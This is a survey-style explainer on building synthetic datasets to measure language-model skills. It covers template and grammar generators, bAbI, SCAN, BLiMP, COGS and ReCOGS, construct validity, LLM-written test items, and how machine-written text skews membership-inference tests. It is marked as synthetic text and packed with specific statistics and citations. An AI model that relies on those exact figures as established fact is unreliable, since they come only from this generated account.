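# Synthetic datasets for measuring skills in language models: design choices and their effect on conclusions

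## What synthetic skill datasets are and what they are used to show

A synthetic skill dataset is a set of questions that a computer program generates to test whether a language model has a particular ability, such as making deductions or keeping track of who is holding what. A language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Researchers also often test models on school exams or questions from real users, but they generate questions when they want to control what every question contains.

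Synthetic data is common in benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They found that 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part, 31.2% included questions that language models had written, and 47.5% added synthetic examples to make the test larger.

### One item, from template to answer

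The simplest way to produce questions is from a template, a fixed text with slots in it. Here is one, modelled on a task that Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) devised in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*:

> PERSON1 is in the PLACE1. PERSON1 picked up the OBJECT. PERSON2 went to the PLACE2. Where is the OBJECT?

A program fills the slots from lists of names, places and objects. Suppose it draws Mary, John, garden, office and apple:

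> Mary is in the garden. Mary picked up the apple. John went to the office. Where is the apple?

To get the answer, the program applies a rule: an object is wherever the person holding it is. Mary has the apple and Mary is in the garden, so the answer is "garden". A second draw from the same lists might give this:

> Daniel is in the kitchen. Daniel picked up the milk. Sandra went to the hallway. Where is the milk?

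The same rule gives "kitchen". Nobody had to read either question to know the right answer.

An item is a question together with its answer. The generator is whatever produces the items. Here it is a short program with a template, some word lists and a rule, but other studies use a much larger set of rules or a language model. Synthetic data are items from a generator. Natural data are texts or questions that arose in ordinary use, such as a customer's complaint, or that people wrote about real material, such as a question about an encyclopedia article.

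The skill is the ability that the study claims to measure. For this template, it might be "combining two stated facts to work out where an object is". The definition shouldn't mention Mary or apples, because a model with the skill should do just as well when the object is a passport and the text is a police report. A model that succeeds only on sentences like the ones above has a narrower ability.

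The template also has a flaw, because the answer is always the first place in the text. A model that repeats the first place it finds will score 100% without working out who holds anything. This is a shortcut, a way of reaching the correct answer on a dataset without using the skill. Moving PERSON2's sentence to the front in some of the items can help, but how much depends on the sampling distribution, meaning how often the generator produces each kind of item. If nine items in ten still open with the person holding the object, repeating the first place scores 90%, and if half do, it scores 50%. Even then, the words "is in" are used only for the holder, so a model that looks for them still scores 100%.

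Weston and colleagues used a more elaborate generator. Their program simulated a small world, like an old text adventure game, in which characters walked around, picked things up and put them down. Constraints kept the world coherent (nobody could pick up something another character already had), and the program determined the answer from the state of the world. A simple grammar then turned the events into English, sometimes using "grabbed" or "took" instead of "picked up".

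### Why generate items at all

The first advantage of synthetic datasets is that their correct answers are known. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of generated tasks for training models, defines each task as a triple E = (I, P, R), where I is an input template, P is a program that generates problems to fill it, and R is a program that checks the response. For a sorting task, P generates a list of numbers and R checks that the model has put them in order. A whole number d sets the difficulty, and a larger d means a longer list.

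Control matters more for drawing conclusions about a skill. Weston and colleagues argued that existing reading tests, with questions about stories or science exams, needed several abilities at once, so nobody could tell from a wrong answer which ability a system lacked. A generator can vary one thing and hold everything else fixed. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) did this for English grammar in *BLiMP*, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ at a single point, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

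Warstadt and colleagues generated all of these pairs with a program because they judged that earlier methods of making them from real text were inadequate. One group had changed the verbs in Wikipedia sentences, which works for subject-verb agreement but doesn't extend to other parts of grammar. Another had passed real sentences through machine translation and back, which produces plenty of errors but doesn't let researchers choose which ones. Warstadt and colleagues then had people judge a sample of the generated pairs from every set, and the majority verdict matched the program's label 96.4% of the time.

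A generator can also keep producing new items, which has become more valuable as models have come to learn from most of the public web, including test questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites evidence that even one copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score. New items avoid this problem, at least for exact copies. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph problems, games and other tasks, each with an automatic checker. Users can raise the difficulty (more nodes in a graph, longer words to spell backwards) and separately vary matters of style, such as variable names, that should make no difference.

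Synthetic datasets also help researchers who train their own small models. When trained on ordinary text, these models often can't do even two-step reasoning, so they guess, and comparing two model designs is uninformative. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) therefore trains them on generated tasks that each isolate one ability, where differences between designs are visible.

### A short history

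Artificial problems are as old as neural networks, but the current line of work on language starts with bAbI (Weston et al., 2015), which had 20 tasks, each testing one skill, and a vocabulary of about 150 words. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small grammar for commands such as "jump around left twice", which a network had to translate into a sequence of actions. Larger template-based tests appeared around 2020, with BLiMP testing grammar and the puzzles in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) testing logic. Libraries of procedural puzzles such as *REASONING GYM* are more recent, as is the practice of asking one language model to write test items for others. For example, *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) used Gemini 3.6 Flash to write 250 new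 questions in the style of each of four older benchmarks, so that the models under test could not have seen them. The new questions did not match the old ones in difficulty, and the paper used them only to check that the overall trends held.

Researchers used bAbI and SCAN to test whether a network could learn a skill after training on some of the items. They use BLiMP and many later datasets to test whether a model that has finished training on ordinary text already has the skill. This distinction has recently become less clear again, because developers now use generators like those in REASONING GYM to train models as well as to test them.

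### Two kinds of conclusion

Researchers use scores on such items to conclude that a model has or lacks a skill. This conclusion is behavioural, meaning it rests only on the model's inputs and outputs.

SCAN shows how much such a conclusion can owe to the data. The grammar produces exactly 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, on part of them and tested on the rest. These are the results for the network that did best overall:

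| What the network had to do after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carry out a random fifth of the commands, having trained on the others | 99.7% |
| Carry out commands needing 24 to 48 actions, having trained on up to 22 | 13.8% |
| Combine "turn left" with other words, having seen that command only alone | 90.0% |
| Combine "jump" with other words, having seen that command only alone | 0.08% |

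Lake and Baroni concluded that the network did not understand how the commands fit together, although the first test alone would have led anyone to the opposite conclusion. They have a plausible explanation for the odd gap between "turn left" and "jump". The network never saw "turn left twice" in training, but it saw the left-turn *action* many times, since "walk left" requires one. It saw the jump action only in the bare command. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputed what the failures meant, arguing that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. A follow-up by Loula and colleagues, which *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises, tried new combinations of familiar words and still found that the networks did not learn the rules.

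With the logic puzzles, later work instead cast doubt on an early success. Clark and colleagues generated small theories made of facts ("Bob is big") and rules ("Big people are rough"), used a formal reasoner to work out what followed, and trained a model to say whether a given statement was true. The model scored 99%, and it did well on chains of reasoning longer than any in its training. Clark and colleagues left open whether it was really reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, built a similar but simpler set of puzzles and sampled them in two ways, either of which could produce any puzzle in the set. A model trained on one sample scored 95.5% on new six-step puzzles from the same sampler, but 57.3% on six-step puzzles from the other. The rules of logic were the same in both, so the model can't have been following them. Zhang and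 colleagues found that it relied on statistical hints, such as the number of rules in a puzzle. The more rules there are, the more likely it is that any given statement follows from them.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust a pass or a fail more. Weston and colleagues trust a fail more, because a system that solves all 20 bAbI tasks may still be far from full reasoning, but one that fails a task will probably fail on real problems of the same kind. Barez and colleagues say nearly the reverse, that behavioural tests can confirm an ability but can't establish that it is absent. They differ partly because they have different systems in mind. The bAbI systems were trained on 1,000 examples of the same task they were tested on, so they had every chance to learn what kind of answer was required. A general-purpose model without that training may get an item wrong because the answer format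 is unfamiliar. The logic puzzles also suggest that a pass doesn't confirm an ability until somebody has looked for shortcuts.

The other kind of conclusion is mechanistic: that certain parts *inside* the model carry out the skill. To follow it, a reader needs a rough picture of a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. That list is the residual stream. The model has many layers, and each layer reads from the stream and adds something back to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers, work on each position separately, transforming what they find there and often supplying stored facts. If one ignores some rescaling, the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum,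 which Barez and colleagues write out in full and which comes to this:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) stands for the numbers the model first assigns to the tokens, and each later term is what one layer's attention heads or MLP added. The stream does no processing of its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between the layers.

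In the example of Mary and the apple, the model has to produce "garden" at the end of the text, but the word appears in the first sentence, and only attention heads can move information between the two positions. A researcher would therefore look for heads that do this. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can remove or swap one head's contribution and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching and the search for circuits (small sets of components that together carry out a task) are based on this idea.

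Mechanistic conclusions also depend on the items, even though they come from experiments on the model itself. These experiments seem to give firmer evidence than answers alone, since two models can compute identical answers in quite different ways. But if "is in" always marks the holder, a researcher may find an attention head that detects "is in", see that the model fails without it, and wrongly report it as the head that tracks objects. Barez and colleagues add that even a correct account is often incomplete, because the components found may be only one of several routes to the answer.

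### Do the results hold for anything but the generated items?

Weston and colleagues raised this worry from the start, writing that their tasks were "not a substitute for real data" and that a method which worked on them should still be shown to work on real data. Generated text is often peculiar. The *BLiMP* generator, for example, produced "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally strange, so any difference in probability must still come from the grammar. That seems right for a single pair, but it is a weaker answer to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), which objects that the templates also produce sentences with little structural variety. A model could handle agreement in all of them and still fail to do so in the longer, messier sentences that people write.

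The same worry applies to research on model design. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) examines whether findings from small generated tasks hold in full-scale training.

Natural-looking tests do not necessarily support safer conclusions, though. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks in invented languages and found them hard even for models with strong scores on established tests of reasoning and language understanding. The paper suggests that the established tests may be at fault. It rejects the objection that the invented languages measure something else, arguing that the abstraction its tasks require is part of most of what people call reasoning.

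This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim based on it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity and 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

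## Stating the skill and the other ways to get the answer right

Before generating any items, a researcher should write down what a good score would show. For a dataset about objects that people move between boxes, "object tracking" is too vague a description of the skill. A more useful one is "Given an English text about where some objects start and how people move them, the model can say which box holds a given object at the end." This description makes it clear that a question about an object that never moves can't test the skill, because the model could just repeat the starting position.

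The researcher also has to say which items the claim covers: how many boxes, how many moves, and whether the text always names the object that somebody moves. An average over a loosely described range can make a skill look half-learned when the system always succeeds on some kinds of item and always fails on others. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, tested a system that works out the grammar of English sentences. It scored 41.4% on 1,000 questions under one label. Wei sorted these questions into ten kinds and found that the system got every question right in six of them (414 questions) and every question wrong in the other four (586 questions). It could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", which asks about the subject of the verb, but not "What did a mouse award to a girl?", which asks about an object. The 41.4% therefore reflects how often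 the generator produced each kind, and the same system would have scored higher with more subject questions.

### Rival explanations

A model can get an item right without using the skill being tested, or get it wrong for reasons unrelated to that skill. Its answers are evidence about the skill only if these other explanations are unlikely. It is best to list them before writing the generator, since ruling one out usually means changing the items.

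Right answers can come from a shortcut, such as always naming the last box in the text, or from memory, if the same item was in the training data. Wrong answers have more varied causes. The model may track the object correctly but fail to write the answer in the required format. Stories with more moves are usually longer, so a drop in accuracy after eight moves might come from the amount of text rather than the number of moves.

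Unfamiliar vocabulary can also lower a score. *COGITAO* (2025) tested models on puzzles about shapes on a grid, with instructions that gave each operation either a plain name ("rotate90") or a code ("t2"). Models including o3 and Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better with the plain names. Part of that gap may reflect real difficulty, because models given the codes had to infer their meanings from examples.

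Even an instruction to reason before answering can lower scores. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models a few examples of a pattern and asked them to apply it to a new case. Across nine datasets, the models scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average when they wrote out their reasoning first. To find out why, the team had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, and scores generally fell as the recitation got longer. So some of the loss came from putting any text at all between the examples and the answer. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and the effect may differ in current ones.

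### Construct validity

Psychologists have worked on construct validity since the 1950s because they have to infer traits like openness to experience from answers to questions.

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the largest check of how benchmark authors handle the problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, which a keyword search cut to 2,189 and a language model then cut to 522. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, kept 445 of these and answered a set of questions about each. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

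Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 21.1% required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be hard for a model. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The reviewers also looked at how benchmark authors chose their items. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the authors used only what was readily available (convenience sampling). Another 27.0% did so in part, although elsewhere the review gives 27.0% as the total. Items chosen this way can reflect the purpose they were originally written for. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics exam, without calculators, so the exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.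 Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling from a defined set of possible items. Random sampling is easy with a generator, but the sample then represents what the generator can produce, which may be much narrower than the skill.

One of the review's authors has tried to measure construct validity statistically. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, starts from two requirements that psychologists use. Scores on tests of the same skill should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should do so more than scores on tests of different skills (discriminant validity). Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions, one of them about tracking shuffled objects. Large models do better at nearly everything, which makes all the tests look alike, so Kearns built model size into the analysis:

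capability = w × log(model size) + residual

score = L × capability + error

Here L measures how strongly each test depends on each capability, and w measures how strongly each capability depends on size. Kearns also rescaled the scores to account for guessing and for accuracy levelling off near 100%.

A standard analysis without these changes found one dominant capability, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns's version found three substantial ones, at 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes this to separating size from capability, but an analysis with the rescaling and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling probably caused most of the difference. The new method also predicted scores on unseen tests with a lower average error than the main existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the improvement was not statistically significant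 (p = 0.64). For now, researchers have to argue for construct validity from the design of the items, because a table of scores can't establish it.

### COGS: when the answer format hides the skill

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wanted to know whether networks can understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. Their generator produced English sentences, and the network had to translate each one into a logical form, a formal statement of its meaning. For "A cat smiled", the correct answer was:

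> cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)

This means that there is a cat, x_1, and a smiling event, x_2, and that the cat is the one smiling. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero. An answer counted as right only if it matched the expected text exactly.

The 24,155 training examples had 21 deliberate gaps, each tested with 1,000 items. In one, phrases like "on the plate" described only the object of a sentence in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but described the subject in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". In another, clauses were nested up to two levels deep in training ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") and three to twelve levels deep in the test. Networks trained only on these examples scored 96–99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds and 16–35% on the gaps. They scored close to zero on the three gaps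 that required new structures rather than just familiar words in new places. Kim and Linzen concluded that higher scores would require networks with a stronger built-in bias towards grammatical structure.

They did consider another explanation for the network's errors on deeply nested sentences. These sentences are long, so their logical forms contain numbers that the network never produced in training. But only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure with the wrong numbers. In 90.3%, the network ended its output too early.

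Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) changed the data, retrained, and came to a different view in *ReCOGS*. They began with symbols that carry no information. The network wrote "x_1" as three tokens, of which "x" and "_" were always the same. Removing those two raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object was a name that the network had seen only on its own. They suggest that the network had learned to write "x" after a comma, because "x" followed a comma 44,846 times in the training data, while even the most common name, Emma, did so only 4,279 times.

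Joining existing training examples end to end and renumbering the words made the examples longer without making any sentence more deeply nested, and most of the failures on deeply nested sentences disappeared. This result is compatible with Kim and Linzen's 0.5%, because a network whose training examples never included a word numbered 60 can go wrong in many ways, including stopping early. Counting only the answers with wrong numbers therefore misses most of the errors.

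The hardest gap was "The cake on the table burned". Because phrases like "on the table" had described only objects, which come late in a sentence, the network had seen them only with high numbers. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data:

| Change to the training data | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some objects moved to the front of the sentence | 8.1% | 18.6% |
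| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| New phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", with their own label in the logical form | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same phrases, with the label already in use for "on the table" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the numbering, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The new phrases in the last two rows also described subjects ("A leaf painting the spaceship froze"), so they showed the network part of the structure that the test was meant to withhold. Moving objects and adding "um" are cleaner changes, and about 80% of the Transformer's errors remained after them. Wu and colleagues also question whether this gap is a fair test, since a learner who meets such phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that the language allows them only there.

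ReCOGS, their revised dataset, drops the "x_", includes the joined examples, the moved objects and the "um"s, and replaces word positions with random numbers. It also lists an event and the roles in it separately, so "A cat smiled" could become:

> cat(31); smile(8) AND agent(8,31)

Scoring ignores the order of the parts and accepts any numbers that link them correctly. The networks can now solve some examples of the hardest gap, but accuracy is only 13.4% for the recurrent network and 4.5% for the Transformer. These scores are low partly because of the random numbers. In *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025), the same Transformer scored 19.7% when trained on a version that keeps the word positions. The old numbering had held the networks back, but it had also helped them by showing which word each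 part of the answer came from.

A simpler format can also remove part of the skill. Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier rewrite of COGS that had no variables and on which models scored much better. In that notation, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which could be about two zebras.

### What has happened since

All of these networks predate 2025, were small, and were trained only on the dataset. Later work has mostly used SLOG, a 2023 successor with 17 new kinds of structure and a scoring rule that ignores variable names and order. Two pretrained models, T5 and LLaMA, scored about 40% on it in 2023. Wei's *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) reports 90.7% for a system that combines a pretrained model with a hand-built grammar. That grammar has categories made for the structures in the test, so the score is weak evidence that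 a network can learn those structures unaided.

Bruns has shown that a perfect score would also be ambiguous. Kim and Linzen had suggested that networks might need to represent sentences as trees, with phrases inside phrases. Bruns wrote a program by hand that builds no trees and uses only operations a Transformer can perform. It matches sentences against 19 flat patterns, with a few extra rules for added phrases and clauses, and it scored 92.2% on the hardest gap and 100% on all the others.

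The answer format still matters for small models in 2026. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn pizza orders into structured data, using six notations that carry the same information. On 1,357 orders written by people, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, ranged from 75.2% to 87.5% depending on the notation. Writing "extra cheese" instead of "+cheese" raised accuracy by 7.8 points, although the answers were about equally long. Shortening the labels in the dataset's original notation to single letters lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, whereas removing symbols had helped in COGS. Nobody can safely guess which format is neutral, so it is worth trying at least two.

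### A specification for tracking objects in boxes

For the box dataset, the researcher can fix each feature of the items, vary it at random, or cross it with other features so that every combination occurs equally often. Crossing takes the most items, but it shows how much each feature matters.

| Feature | Choice | Rival explanation this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | Fix at five | Some items are easier to guess |
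| Answer format | Fix: the box's name, accepting "red", "the red box" and "in the red box" | The model knows the box but words the answer differently |
| Written reasoning | Fix: none before the answer | One model had more room to reason than another |
| Place of the right box in the text | Vary: first, last or in between, equally often | The model repeats the first or last box |
| Verbs ("puts", "moves", "drops") | Vary, independently of the answer | The model reacts to one particular word |
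| Mix of people, objects and boxes | Vary: a new draw for each study | The model remembers the item |
| Moves of the object in question | Cross: one, two or four of the eight moves in each story | A good average hides failures on longer chains |
| Length of the text | Cross: 15 or 30 sentences, with filler about other things | The model fails because the text is long |
| How the text refers to the object | Cross: "moves the apple to the red box" or "tips everything in the blue box into the red box" | The model copies the box from the last sentence that mentions the apple |
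| Names of the boxes | Cross: colours or invented words ("the dax box") | The model fails on unfamiliar words, or succeeds only on familiar ones |

The four crossed features give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, or 1,200 items at 50 each. Some stories in which the apple never moves are also worth adding. These require no tracking, so a model that gets them wrong has trouble reading the text or giving the answer, and its other errors are weak evidence about its tracking. Bean and colleagues recommend separate tests of this kind for any side ability that a task requires.

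Each feature held fixed across the items narrows the claim that the results can support. A model that does well on these items can track an object among five boxes without writing out its reasoning. To claim more, a researcher must also vary the number of boxes and the way the model answers.

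## Choosing how items are written: rules, solvers or language models

Once the specification for the box dataset fixes what the stories must contain, a program or a language model can write them and work out the answers. A program can use templates, a grammar, a logic solver or a simulated world. Its answers are reliable, but its English is often stiff. A language model writes more natural English, but its answers need checking and its items can be too easy.

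### Programs that compute the answer

Templates take the least work. Somebody writes the text and a rule for the answer in an hour or two, and a program then generates the items with no further writing. The answers are right as long as the rule holds for every combination of words, but the program has no way to check whether a combination makes sense. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, looked again at 348 BLiMP sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people. In 19 of the pairs (5.5%), at most half of the judges chose the sentence that the program had labelled as grammatical. In one of these, the program had labelled "James is pleasant to flee from" as better than "James is apt to flee from", and the judges split evenly.

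A grammar builds sentences from rules that can apply inside one another, such as "a sentence can be a name, the words 'said that' and another sentence". SCAN and COGS work this way. The researcher knows the exact structure of every sentence, and the same rules can produce its meaning. It is harder to control how often each structure appears. If each clause contains another with probability 0.3, only 0.3³ = 2.7% of sentences have three or more levels of nesting. Tests of grammar also need ungrammatical sentences, and a random change to a grammatical sentence may not produce one. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) made such items by swapping or replacing brackets in well-formed strings, then checked that every result was ungrammatical. Grammars take more expertise to write than templates, and a mistake in one rule can spoil thousands of items.

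For deduction problems, a logic solver can compute the answers, as in Clark and colleagues' puzzles. Good solvers are free, so most of the work is translating the problems into English. The solver guarantees only the answer to the formal problem. If "A or B" in the logic allows both to be true but a reader takes it to mean only one, the answer may be wrong for the English version.

A simulated world, like the one behind bAbI, lets the researcher ask about any object at any moment without writing a new rule, but it takes the longest to build. Random events also make poor stories unless the programmer intervenes, because an object may never move or may end up back where it started.

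Rule-based programs and solvers make few kinds of mistake but repeat each kind in many items, so reading 20 or 30 items from each template or rule will usually reveal the mistakes. Language models' mistakes vary more from item to item, so finding them takes a larger sample.

### Language models as writers

A language model can tell the box story as a police report or a text message, with wording that nobody would have thought to put in a template. But the researcher can no longer guarantee that every item is valid, because the model may ignore an instruction, write a question with two right answers, or give a wrong answer.

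Giving a model a source text helps it write test items. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had models read a passage, pick a topic in it, and write a question, an answer and a justification. The models under test saw only the question, which made their task harder than the writer's. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 questions that one model, gpt-oss-120b, had written from textbooks, and found 111 correct. One of the nine failures asked for an equation with a certain property and listed a single answer, although many equations have it. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. If it matches the 7.5% found in the sample, a perfect model would score about 92.5%, and a gap between two models near that level would be weak evidence that one is better.

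Having a language model write the items costs very little. An average run with gpt-4.1, the most expensive model that Majurski and Matuszek used, cost $16, including the testing. Most of the expense is paying people to check the items.

Researchers can also limit what the model decides. In *SOMA* (2026), a test about videos of people's movements, a model only fills in fixed question templates, while rules derive the right and wrong answers from existing annotations. For *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) instructed 25 models to write library-style documents. In the more controlled part of the dataset, a program drew each document's subject, genre and audience independently. Subject and genre go together in real collections, so a model being tested could guess one from the other. Independent draws prevent this, but they also produce odd combinations, such as sermons about biotechnology for a professional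 audience.

Instructions have side effects, though. The name of a document's subject appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of Bommarito's documents, compared with 6.1% of comparable passages from real books. Topic names leaked more often, and Bommarito tried telling the models not to use them as labels. In one model, this cut the share of documents with the leak from 82.2% to 4.4%. But a judge that did not know which instruction had been used found that coverage of the assigned topics fell by 11.7 percentage points, so Bommarito kept the original instruction.

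### Rewriting CondaQA and DROP

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) is the most careful comparison with human writers. The study used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP has questions about quantities, and CondaQA has questions about what follows from a negation. CondaQA also includes edited passages that can change the answer. For example, one question is whether a man could use his guitar after a fire. In the original passage, the fire destroys nearly everything he owns except a guitar and a car. In the edited version, it destroys the guitar too.

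The instructions written for the original human writers worked badly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues split the task into steps. They had the model write eight questions per passage and used further model calls to pick the first one that met the guidelines. One of the researchers then checked the results by hand. In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. In an earlier check, all 16 questions from the final DROP prompt were valid, which would happen about one time in seven if the prompt's true validity rate were 88.7%.

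Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students compared human-written and generated items in random order. They often preferred the generated ones, and judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated items are simpler and follow the guidelines more literally.

To compare difficulty, they kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer. Collecting those answers cost $1,744. These are the scores, with accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a measure of how far the words of the model's answer match the correct one:

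| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP. But Llama-3.3 answered a question correctly for all four versions of a passage less often with generated items (36.4%) than with human-written ones (51.2%). GPT-4o went from last place on the human-written CondaQA questions to first on the generated ones. With only 59 generated CondaQA questions, each of those scores could be off by about 10 points, so some of the reordering may be chance.

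The DROP gap probably overstates the difference. The human-written questions in this comparison were unusually hard and came from a small set that other researchers had chosen to edit. On 1,000 other human-written DROP questions, GPT-4o scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues ruled out a scoring bug but did not find out why the small set was so hard.

They suggest that the generated questions lack the creativity of human-written ones, and that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions easier. Filtering out questions that annotators disagreed on may also have made the set easier, since such questions are often hard.

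### Using a model to check the items

Tang and Qu tested whether language models could do the checking instead of people, who are the main expense. They gave three recent models the BLiMP pairs and a similar set in Quebec French, and asked which sentence in each pair was better. The models found only 9–20% of the English pairs whose label people had rejected, while a single human judge found 47%.

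The checking models also rejected good pairs, which tended to be harder for other models. Tang and Qu gave the pairs to ten other language models. Among pairs that people accepted, accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those the main checking model had rejected than on those it had passed. Deleting everything it rejected raised the average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change it. The checker and the models under test tend to make the same mistakes, so the filter removes items that would reveal those mistakes. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the filter mainly distorts claims about how accurate models are. A checking model is still useful for choosing which items a person should read first, as long as a person decides what to delete.

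### Do generated tests agree with human-written ones?

Majurski and Matuszek compared the two on a larger scale. They took 100 passages with human-written questions from each of 12 datasets, and had 13 models write new questions from the same passages. The human questions often made no sense without the passage ("What day was the game played on?"), so a model first rewrote them slightly. It also added wrong options where these were missing. They then tested a range of models on both sets of questions.

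When a mix of five models wrote the multiple-choice questions, the correlation between accuracy on the human questions and accuracy on the generated ones was 0.743. Scores on the human questions therefore account for about 55% (0.743 squared) of the variation in scores on the generated ones. Each data point is one model on one dataset, so some of the agreement may come from datasets that are easy in both versions. A correlation also doesn't measure constant differences, so it would be just as high if every model scored 10 points more on the generated questions. The order of the models, averaged over the datasets, agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.907.

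With gpt-4.1-mini as the only writer, the correlation of accuracies fell to 0.276. Its questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%, leaving almost no differences to compare. Majurski and Matuszek attribute the high scores to long, detailed questions. One question in their paper, written by a different model, asks when the French navy defended the fortress of Louisbourg, and adds that the fortress is on Cape Breton Island and that the defence protected the approach to Quebec. Each extra fact may help a model recall the right passage from its training data.

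This explanation is plausible but unproven. Models tended to gain more on longer questions, but the trend was rough, and nobody shortened the questions to see whether the gain disappeared. Length alone can't be the cause, because the generated CondaQA questions were easier than the human ones despite being shorter (18 words on average against 27). In CondaQA the model has the passage in front of it, so a longer question may require more reasoning, whereas in Majurski and Matuszek's tests it answers from memory and extra detail works as a hint.

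A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better questions, either. The correlation was 0.578 for gpt-4.1 and 0.650 for the much smaller gemma-3-4b. It makes sense to try several models as writers on a topic that already has human questions, and drop any whose questions nearly every model gets right.

### When machine-written text drives the measurement

Some measurements are affected by who wrote the text, regardless of its content. The clearest case is the membership inference test, which is used to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest version assumes that a model assigns higher probability to texts it was trained on. To check whether such a test works, researchers need texts that were definitely not in the training data, and newly generated text looks like an easy source.

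*Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) shows that using machine-written text for comparison can reverse the result of a simple test for whether a text was in a model's training data. On Wikipedia, the test scored texts from the training data of the model GPT-Neo higher than unseen human texts 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. Naseh and Mireshghallah then replaced each unseen text with a continuation that Llama 3.1 wrote from its first 30 tokens. The figure fell to 20%, so the machine-written text usually scored higher than the real training text. With continuations by GPT-3.5, the figure was 39% on Wikipedia and 61% on scientific papers. A version of the test that adjusts for how much a file-compression program can shrink the text stayed above chance throughout.

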